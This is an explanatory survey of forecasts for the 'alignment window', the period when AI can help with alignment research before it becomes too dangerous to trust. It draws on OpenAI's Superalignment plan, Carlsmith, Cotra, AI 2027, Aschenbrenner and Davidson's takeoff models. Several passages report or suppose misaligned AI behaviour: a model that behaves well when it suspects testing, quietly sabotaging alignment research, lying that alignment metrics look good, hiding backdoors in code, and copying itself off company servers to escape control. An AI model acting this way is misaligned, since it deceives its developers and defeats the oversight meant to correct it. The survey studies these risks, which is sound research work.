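# Forecasts of when AI can help with alignment research and when it becomes too dangerous to rely on

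## What a forecast of this period has to date

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to check whether they do. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, posed the hardest version of the problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Much of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research. Some groups study a model's internal computations for signs of deception (interpretability). Others develop methods that use AI to help people judge answers they couldn't easily judge alone (scalable oversight), or deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether their methods catch it.

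Several authors hope to hand much of alignment research to AI. OpenAI reasoned that current training methods depend on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise an AI much smarter than they are. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and run it at very large scale on the rest of the problem. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, that the work may have to happen fast, and that human experts are few and slow. He adds that an AI able to do top-level alignment research should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the AI researcher first and have its help.

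The chance to use AI for alignment research is temporary because an AI that can run alignment experiments can run most other machine-learning experiments too, and its developer will use it to build a more capable successor. Ajeya Cotra, who formerly led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026 that the plan to use AI for safety research needs a period in which AI is good enough to transform that research but not yet uncontrollably powerful. She said that people have to be able to see this period coming, and that it has to last at least six months or a year even without any drastic slowdown. The plan would not work, she said, if AI went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks.

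Here, the *alignment window* means the period from when AI adds substantially to alignment research until AI is too dangerous or too untrustworthy for anyone to rely on that work. A forecast of the window has to date both its *opening marker*, the capability or event that starts it, and its *closing marker*, the capability or event that ends it.

### Where the window opens and closes

By the loosest standard, the period starts when AI becomes a useful assistant. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the coming years, AI assistants speed up a leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and a reader could start the period there.

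Full automation of coding is a stricter test, and forecasters define it in two ways. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers, with each copy doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, uses the "automated coder" instead in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Neither definition includes alignment research, so anyone who uses one of these milestones to date the start of the period has to assume that better coding carries over to alignment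 research.

Carlsmith sets the most demanding standard for when the period begins. AI must safely do every cognitive task of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls such AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team. By this standard, AI could provide useful assistance for years before the period began.

Forecasts can differ on which event ends the period as well as on when it ends. One such event is an AI gaining the ability to escape, meaning that it could copy itself to outside servers, evade detection and keep running there. A developer can test for this ability. Another is adversarial misalignment, in which an AI knowingly works against its developer to pursue different goals. This is much harder to observe because such an AI has a strong reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so the period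 could end without anyone noticing. The third is the arrival of superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is the level OpenAI named as the danger.

Authors also disagree about whether adversarial misalignment ends the window at all. Carlsmith thinks people might still get safe research out of a scheming AI, provided they can check its work thoroughly, stop it from holding back and block its other routes to harm. He uses "sweet spot" for the case where an AI yields much useful work and cannot do catastrophic harm. He finds the prospect of relying on a scheming AI frightening and would accept it only as a stopgap. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the misaligned system quietly sabotages the small fraction of alignment research that might expose it or solve the alignment problem.

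With so many markers in use, one story can contain windows of very different lengths. *AI 2027* places an AI that could survive an escape in January 2027, a superhuman coder in March, an adversarially misaligned AI in September and superintelligence in December. If the window opens with the superhuman coder, subtracting the dates gives six months if misalignment closes it and nine if superintelligence does. If the ability to survive an escape closes it, there is no window, because that ability arrives two months before the coder. Comparing different authors' closing dates therefore means little unless they use the same marker.

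### Takeoff, effective compute and the progress multiplier

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that automates part of research to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. Takeoff overlaps with the alignment window but is a different period, since AI may become useful for alignment research well before takeoff begins and untrustworthy halfway through it.

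Forecasters often track AI progress in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that trains with ten times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient raises its effective compute thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasting models can therefore treat more chips and better algorithms as substitutes. The AI Futures Project's model estimates the effective compute that an automated coder requires from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI would improve its own algorithms, each improvement would speed up the next, and effective compute would rise rapidly even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

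The *AI R&D progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, as *AI 2027* defines it, a company makes in one week the progress that would have taken a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so it is much smaller than the *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work because of AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but put the multiplier at only 5, because researchers must still wait for results, interpret them and decide what to try next.

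If writing code takes up half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, such bottlenecks still keep the whole project from running quite twice as fast, because it takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of its original time. Kokotajlo and Lifland get a higher number partly because they also count other gains, such as more flexibility in choosing which projects to run.

A multiplier applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes total progress about 5 times faster while the supply of chips grows at its normal rate. A multiplier also measures speed only relative to human research. *AI 2027* gives the example that if the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human research, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but this might happen only five to ten times before diminishing returns and hard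 limits stopped it.

### Length of the window and work done in it

The calendar length of the window is a poor measure of what people can get out of it. The better quantity is the research done, counted in months of work at the human pace. Divide the window into stretches of length t₁, t₂ and so on, during which AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by m₁, m₂ and so on. The work done is then

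W = m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + … + mₙtₙ

Suppose that AI speeds up alignment research fivefold for six months, after which nobody can rely on it. Those six months would yield 6 × 5 = 30 months of research at the human pace, six of which people would have done anyway. Two months at 25 times the human pace would yield 50. A forecast of a faster takeoff may therefore include more alignment work than a forecast of a slower one, at least in theory.

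The work done in the period may be worth less than its total on paper because the multiplier usually rises. In an invented example, a six-month window has three months at a multiplier of 2, two months at 5 and one month at 25. The total is 6 + 10 + 25 = 41 months of work, 25 of them from the last month. If the AI becomes untrustworthy one month earlier than its developer believes, more than half of the work is suspect. Any steeply rising multiplier puts most of the work just before the closing marker, when the AI doing it is hardest to check.

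The formula also requires a multiplier for *alignment* research, but the published multipliers are for algorithmic progress. There are reasons to expect the alignment multiplier to be lower. Carlsmith points out that capabilities research often has a clear number to improve. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well, but some of it is conceptual, which people can check only by thinking hard about whether an argument holds. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike expected machine learning in general to become very good at designing and running experiments. He said that speeding up alignment in particular would mean automating the other part of the job, from choosing high-level research directions to deciding what to do next. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*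 went further and suggested that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because it has objective measures such as revenue and researchers can try again after a failure.

Cotra is more hopeful about the experimental part. She says a big chunk of safety research looks very similar to machine-learning research, and that her friends who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. This evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from people doing the work. Carlsmith notes that trouble with evaluation will also slow the automation of capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem.

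Even a modest difference between the two multipliers can leave alignment research far behind. If AI speeds up capabilities research fivefold for six months and alignment research only twofold, alignment research advances by 12 months' worth of work, while the systems it has to make safe advance by 30. Cotra also describes an extreme case, in which AI is superb at improving other AI and poor at everything else, including safety research. Takeoff would then finish without a period in which AI could help with alignment research.

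### Reading the dates

Most of these dates summarise a probability distribution, but not all in the same way. The *median* is the date by which the author gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The *modal year* is the single most likely year. The mode usually comes earlier, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and spreads the rest thinly over later years has a modal year of 2027 and a median in 2030. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) also lists the date that a model produces when every parameter is set to its median value, which can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations.

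A scenario has to give each event a single date, which may not be any author's median. When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was the team's modal (single most likely) year, and their medians were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working, but that they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the group's change of mind look larger than it was.

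Medians also make it hard to estimate the window's length, because the gap between the median opening and closing dates can differ from the median length. If the window is equally likely to run from 2027 to 2028, from 2029 to 2034 or from 2033 to 2035, the median opening is 2029 and the median closing is 2034, five years apart. But the three possible windows last one, five and two years, so the median length is two years.

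A *conditional forecast*, one that holds only if a stated assumption does, can avoid this by fixing the start date. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow after that. Their median for superintelligence is then April 2028, so subtracting the start date correctly gives a median gap of about a year. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so the median alone conveys very little of what they believe. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the median of its supporting model.

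*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive, also assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no significant supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or AI companies. The last assumption directly affects the window, because a slowdown is the most obvious way to lengthen it. Cotra expects AI to go from automating AI research to being vastly superhuman in about one year by default, and would prefer that it take ten or twenty.

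## OpenAI's four-year alignment goal and Situational Awareness

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, would lead the new Superalignment team. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the four years. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments strong enough to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

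Before OpenAI's team could hand any work to an automated alignment researcher, it had to align that researcher, using a training method that would work even where people could not judge the answers. It also had to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and test its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. *AISN 14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, explained OpenAI's phrase "iteratively align superintelligence" as meaning that the first automated researcher would help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next. The fictional company in *AI 2027* follows much the same plan.

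The compute pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it was a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of what it acquired later. Training compute for leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. If OpenAI's total compute had grown at that rate, it would have been a hundred times as large by 2027, and the pledge would have been 0.2% of it.

Four years from the announcement is July 2027. OpenAI gave no date for the automated researcher and said only that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", so the alignment window has to be inferred from the four-year goal. According to the host of AXRP, the four years had to cover both building the automated researcher and using it, so the window had to open well before July 2027. The team would have had about two and a half years to spare if superintelligence came at the end of 2029, but no time to spare if it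 came in mid-2027.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike had both left. In April, the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the original announcement. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he kept the idea of handing alignment research to AI and gave dates for it.

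### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI (artificial general intelligence). He doesn't give a probability for that date.

Aschenbrenner bases this forecast on growth in effective compute, which he counts in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs". He estimates that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, hardware contributed about 3.5 to 4 OOMs and better algorithms another 1 to 2. He expects 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5.

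His best guess of five OOMs is at the high end of what his inputs support. He estimates that hardware and algorithms each add about half an OOM a year, which makes four OOMs in four years. The fifth would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls such a cluster plausible, but the cluster he considers very likely would cost tens of billions and add only two OOMs from hardware.

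He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model could get the background information that a new employee picks up in the first month, learn to use a computer as people do, or think for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought that by 2027 such changes would turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers who could work on a project independently for weeks.

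To translate OOMs into abilities, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He reasons that another jump of the same size should produce something like a PhD graduate or an expert.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that progress could stall because companies were running short of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He guessed that companies would find a way around this. He also argues that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than over years. Companies are getting through OOMs unusually fast this decade because they can multiply their spending, which they can't do for much longer. He therefore thinks AGI is most likely to come late this decade, and that if it hasn't come within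 five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

### A decade of progress in a year

Once AI can do AI research, a company can run many copies of it. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* Aschenbrenner estimates how many from 2024 prices. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, and an hour on an A100, a common AI chip, cost about a dollar. He expects companies to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, and he assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. With 30 million chips, the calculation is

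30,000,000 × 33,000 ÷ 6,000 = 165 million human researchers

Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million and sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million. The conversion from tokens to people is very crude, as he says, but his argument doesn't need it to be accurate. If an hour of human thought were equivalent to ten times as many tokens, the company would still have 10 million AI researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading lab in 2024. He adds that a company could instead run about a million copies at 100 times human speed.

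Situational Awareness assumes that a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster. Human researchers improve algorithms by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, or five OOMs in a decade, so automated researchers would make the same five-OOM improvement in a year or less. This would be another jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AI that is already as good as the best researchers.

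### Aligning AI during the intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner expects the usual method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fail somewhere in this jump. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the behaviour they approve of. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he imagines a rater looking at a million lines of code in a programming language the AI invented. The rater can't tell whether the code contains a back door, so training can't discourage the AI from putting one in.

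Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks human researchers can extend current methods to "somewhat-superhuman" systems, which he compares to a smart high-schooler supervising a PhD graduate. He expects even the first automated researchers to be somewhat superhuman, because by the time AI can do the hardest part of a researcher's job, it will be far better than people at the easier parts, which probably include coding.

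One method is to have a second AI point out suspicious lines in the code. Aschenbrenner expects this to help when there is too much for a person to check, but he is less hopeful about ideas that no human can understand. For those he relies more on generalisation, the hope that an AI trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions they can't. He and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a small model to supervise a larger one, and found that generalisation closed some of the gap between the two but by no means all of it. Early systems may also reason in written English, which would let people read that reasoning and catch any plotting. He thinks these methods have a "pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working on somewhat-superhuman systems.

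Aschenbrenner doesn't think people can align true superintelligence directly. After a decade's worth of new algorithms, AI may have a completely different design and no longer reason in English, so methods that worked on earlier systems may stop working. Neither the AI that people need to study nor the millions of automated researchers who could study it will exist until the intelligence explosion is under way. Automated alignment research therefore has to happen in the same months as the fastest progress in capabilities.

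Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence in the alignment methods before each further OOM. His scenario of five OOMs in a year would leave about ten weeks for each, though he does not state the ten-week figure himself. The schedule could be worse in practice because, as he notes, a company might do only one or two large training runs during the explosion. Each would include several OOMs of improvements, leaving no intermediate models to test.

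He says companies should be willing to give a "large fraction" of their compute to automated alignment research if necessary, and elsewhere in the chapter he speaks of a large majority, but he doesn't give a percentage. Monitoring the AI might take as much compute as running it.

He would also give up some of the United States' lead over China. His example in *The Free World Must Prevail* is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and in *IV. The Project* it is a three-month delay before the next training run. These are illustrations, and he doesn't say how many months he would give up in total. He argues that a two-year lead would leave room for such delays, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He considers an international safety treaty fanciful. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development between late 2026 and 2028, and he favours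 this partly because competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down.

Much could go wrong even with this extra time. Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers reporting that the alignment metrics look good while nobody at the company understands the system well enough to confirm it. These AI researchers might be lying. Alignment research could also fall behind capabilities research, because it lacks the clear metrics that Carlsmith mentions and because competition pushes companies towards capabilities. The first failure that anyone notices might be a catastrophe.

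He therefore wants further defences to keep an alignment failure from being catastrophic, such as running the AI on computers cut off from the internet and leaving dangerous biology out of its training data. These could lengthen the window by making a misaligned AI less dangerous to use. But he doubts they would work against true superintelligence, and in 2024 he wasn't sure people would even notice if a model copied itself out of a company's servers.

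### The length of the window

Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from fully automating AI research to being vastly superhuman in about a year, perhaps in only a few months and at most in a few years. He doesn't call this period an alignment window, but treating it as one is a natural inference because he expects automated researchers to do most of the alignment work during it.

His faster schedule has AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also gives a slower one, in which the last part of a researcher's job is hard to automate:

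| Period | What AI can do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027/28 | Over 90% of AI research | 3 times or more |
| 2028/29 | All of AI research, leading to superintelligence | 10 times or more |

His dates imply that the window lasts about one or two years if it opens at the second stage of this schedule. On either schedule, the automated researchers could easily arrive after July 2027, the date by which OpenAI had meant to reach its alignment goal with their help.

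Aschenbrenner gives no multiplier for alignment research, so the amount of alignment work that fits in the window also has to be estimated. If alignment research sped up tenfold, like algorithmic progress, a one-year window would hold ten years of work at the human pace, and a six-month delay would add five more. The speedup might be much larger for work that doesn't have to wait for experiments, because millions of AI researchers would be joining a field where Aschenbrenner counted perhaps a few dozen people working seriously on the problem in 2024.

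### Bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner agrees that the need to run experiments is the most serious difficulty for the one-year figure. Automated researchers would have no more chips than human researchers, so they might spend most of their time waiting for results. He replies that they could learn a lot from small experiments. By 2027, he estimates, a company could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's size in a year. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers who had read every paper and past result could predict many outcomes without running the experiments. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

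James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, objects that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people in the labs who work on frontier algorithms, yet the academics contribute little to frontier progress. Bradbury thinks this is because they don't have enough compute. Aschenbrenner answers that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to lab researchers, that until recently most didn't work on language models, and that they don't know what the labs know. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but didn't move much faster.

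These are good reasons not to conclude much from the academics, but they don't show that better researchers could get ten times as much out of the same chips. The length of the window depends heavily on that number. With a speed-up of three instead of ten, a decade of progress would take more than three years.

Another objection is that new ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner accepts this but thinks AI labour would grow faster than the difficulty. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If AI did the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would provide a hundred times more research effort, but the next hundredfold gain would need only ten times more, so progress would accelerate. He argues that even if it didn't, the initial increase in researchers would be large enough to produce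 several orders of magnitude of progress before it slowed.

This calculation's weak point is that it counts only researchers. By Aschenbrenner's own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and some of the algorithmic progress presumably came from having more chips for experiments. The number of chips wouldn't grow like that in an explosion driven by software alone, so the historical record may overstate the returns to research effort. Aschenbrenner cites work by Tom Davidson, Carl Shulman and the research group Epoch AI that reached similar conclusions to his.

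### Critics of the 2027 date

Other critics doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less confident than Aschenbrenner that the straight trend lines would continue, or that they would mean in practice what Aschenbrenner thought. He also considered the comparison with schoolchildren more flawed than Aschenbrenner did, though he gave it a decent chance of leading to roughly the right answer. But if AI did reach the level of a remote coworker, he found Aschenbrenner's timeline from there "strangely slow", and a faster one would make the window even shorter.

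GPT-4 matched a smart high-schooler mainly in exams. It beat most students on the SAT and on advanced school tests, but a good student can also work on a project for a whole term. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the length of task GPT-4 could do at about four minutes of human work, which is far less than a high-schooler can manage. Aschenbrenner knew about this weakness and thought unhobbling would fix it. That depended on whether long tasks needed a few extra skills or an ability the models lacked altogether.

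Progress since then supports Aschenbrenner on this point. Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that the length rose to 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by May 2026. He says Cotra considers about 100 hours a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026. The length grew eight- to tenfold in each full year from 2022 to 2025. If it keeps growing ninefold a year from the 2025 figure, it will be about 50 hours at the end of 2026 and nearly 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, at the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI that can work on a project for weeks by 2027 would therefore come true if the trend continues.

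An AI that does long tasks may still fall short of his definition of AGI, which requires doing all of an AI researcher's work. The figures are for tasks that a model completes about half the time, and those tasks have clearer goals than most research. Clark points out that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into pieces that take a few hours, which AI can increasingly do. Somebody still has to choose the pieces and interpret the results, which may well take longest to automate.

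As of October 2026, Aschenbrenner's date is still more than a year away. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its 2026 goal of an automated research "intern", and it is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028. That would be a few months later than his faster schedule and well ahead of his slower one. His forecast that superintelligence would follow within about a year remains untested, because no company has fully automated its research.

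## Tom Davidson's takeoff models read as estimates of the alignment window

Tom Davidson, whom Aschenbrenner cites on accelerating progress, published a formal model of takeoff a year before *Situational Awareness*. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, he estimated how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it. In 2025 he co-wrote two papers for Forethought, a research organisation, about what happens once AI can do all AI research without human help.

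None of these models includes alignment research or a threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Davidson points out that his 2023 framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, or when a misaligned AI would be able to kill everyone. Estimating an alignment window from the models requires picking two points on a curve of general AI progress and measuring the time between them.

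Davidson had something close to the alignment window in mind. In the full version of the 2023 work, *Takeoff speeds report*, he writes that developers may build AIs that resemble dangerous ones before they build the dangerous ones themselves. He expects alignment work on these earlier systems to be especially useful, and a faster takeoff leaves less time for it. He means research on these AIs, whoever does it, while the alignment window concerns research done with their help, but both would have to happen in roughly the same period.

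### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson divides cognitive work into tasks and weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could adapt within a year, and there are enough chips to run all the copies required. He measures takeoff as the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of tasks, which he values at about $10 trillion a year, and 100%. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

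In the model, AI masters tasks in order of the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. Davidson measures this in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

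Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of this gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that AI might need two more jumps of that size to cross the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes and IQ scores suggests only about two. Tasks that take months might require much more training than tasks that take seconds, which would widen the gap. But if companies find it hard to hand AI only part of a job, AI may not automate even 20% of work until it can do nearly everything, which would make the gap narrow.

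Developers can cross the gap with better algorithms, with chips that do more computation per dollar, or by spending more on the largest training run. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit, and global spending on chips doubles about every three years. Research on chips and algorithms also grows faster. A simple calculation that includes only human investment gives a takeoff of eight years, and adding several delays and bottlenecks lengthens it to twelve.

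AI shortens takeoff by speeding up research on algorithms and chips and by making the economy grow faster, which pays for larger training runs. With Davidson's best guesses for every input, these effects cut takeoff from twelve years to about five.

Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it helps. Suppose that AI can do a share x of the tasks in some kind of research. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). Running more AIs than the number of people they replaced raises output further, but only up to a ceiling, because the research still needs the human tasks. Davidson combines the tasks in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, a standard tool in economics in which a single parameter, ρ, sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The ceiling is

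1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If AI does half the tasks, research goes between two and eight times as fast. At 75% the range is 4 to 64, so the speedup depends heavily on the last tasks left to humans.

Research also needs inputs other than human or AI labour. In the model, software research needs computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips can hold back progress even after AI does all the cognitive work. Hardware research similarly needs physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

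### The distribution for takeoff length

Epoch, which programmed the model, ran it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, compared with five years in the best-guess run. It is shorter partly because the gap leading up to an AI can't be enormous if that AI turns out to be easy to build, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

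Davidson then adjusted the results by eye. The model leaves out some ways in which AI could improve abruptly, as well as several delays in training and deploying it. His own distribution is therefore wider than the model's in both directions. This table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation:

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks: model | All cognitive tasks: Davidson | Software and hardware R&D: model | Software and hardware R&D: Davidson |
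|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | – | 0.9 | – |
| 3% | – | 0.1 | – | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |
| 99% | 28 | – | 30.7 | – |

The model's figures assume that AI reaches full automation by 2100. Davidson also described his own probabilities as "massively in flux".

### Window lengths from the 2023 model

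If the alignment window opens when AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks and closes when it can automate 100%, it lasts as long as takeoff does. Davidson's median for that is three years, with an 80% interval from about four months to twenty years. He gives some support for closing the window at 100%, because he believes that by the end of takeoff AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But an AI might gain that power, or start to deceive its developer, well before it could automate every cognitive task. Three years is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the median window than to a central one.

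The R&D columns are more relevant to when AI starts to help with alignment, because much alignment work resembles other machine-learning research. Their median is five years. This figure is higher because AI may take over much of AI research early on, so the measured period starts sooner. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do 40% of R&D tasks.

The window is much shorter if it opens only when AI meets Carlsmith's stricter standard of doing all of alignment research as well as the top human experts. That is close to the point where Davidson's takeoff ends. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would arrive less than a year later, mainly because AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold. The window would then last less than a year, even though takeoff might have taken three.

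The model also implies that people who expect advanced AI soon should expect a shorter window than the median. If AI is easy to build, the gap between 20% and 100% has to be small, and companies could cross much of it by spending more, because they are still far from the limit on how many chips they can put into a single training run. The model's median date for full automation was 2043, so its three-year median mostly describes worlds in which AI arrives much later than in Aschenbrenner's forecast. The rows nearer the top of the table are a better fit for someone who thinks AI will automate everything by 2028.

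The amount of alignment work that would fit into a three-year window depends heavily on the bottlenecks. Suppose that AI can do 20% of the tasks in alignment research during the first year, 50% during the second and 75% during the third. If Davidson's formula held for alignment research, the three years would yield about 7 years of work at the human pace with the smallest boost and more than 70 with the largest. The larger figure would require a huge number of AI researchers, and the tasks left to people would have to slow them no more than Davidson guesses. Checking conceptual arguments might well slow them more.

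It would also be hard to tell when this window had opened. Davidson acknowledges that nobody can straightforwardly measure what share of cognitive tasks AI could automate. Economic growth is easier to measure, but he warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous abilities. This is a serious problem for Cotra's plan, which depends on people seeing the period coming.

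### Returns to software research

In his 2023 model, Davidson cautiously assumed that algorithms had been doubling in efficiency every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields pointed to every one or two years. He noted that a faster rate would shorten takeoff. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used a doubling time of about six months, based on an estimate of about eight months for the efficiency of training language models and a rougher estimate of about four months for the efficiency of running them.

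They asked whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had automated all of AI research if the number of chips stayed fixed. They call an AI that can automate all of this research ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). A software intelligence explosion would happen only if better software improved the automated researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Which of the two wins depends on a number they call r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If S is the level of software and C is the cumulative research effort,

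S = k × C^r

where k is a constant. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S. It follows that each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

If r = 2, software doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of about 1.41, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for each doubling, so each doubling needs four times as much new research as the last and takes twice as long, even with twice as many researchers.

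Eth and Davidson suggest that automating AI research might initially cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. Starting from two months, the equation gives these times, in months:

| Doubling of software | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 1.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 2 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 2 | 32 |
| Total for five | 5.6 | 10 | 62 |

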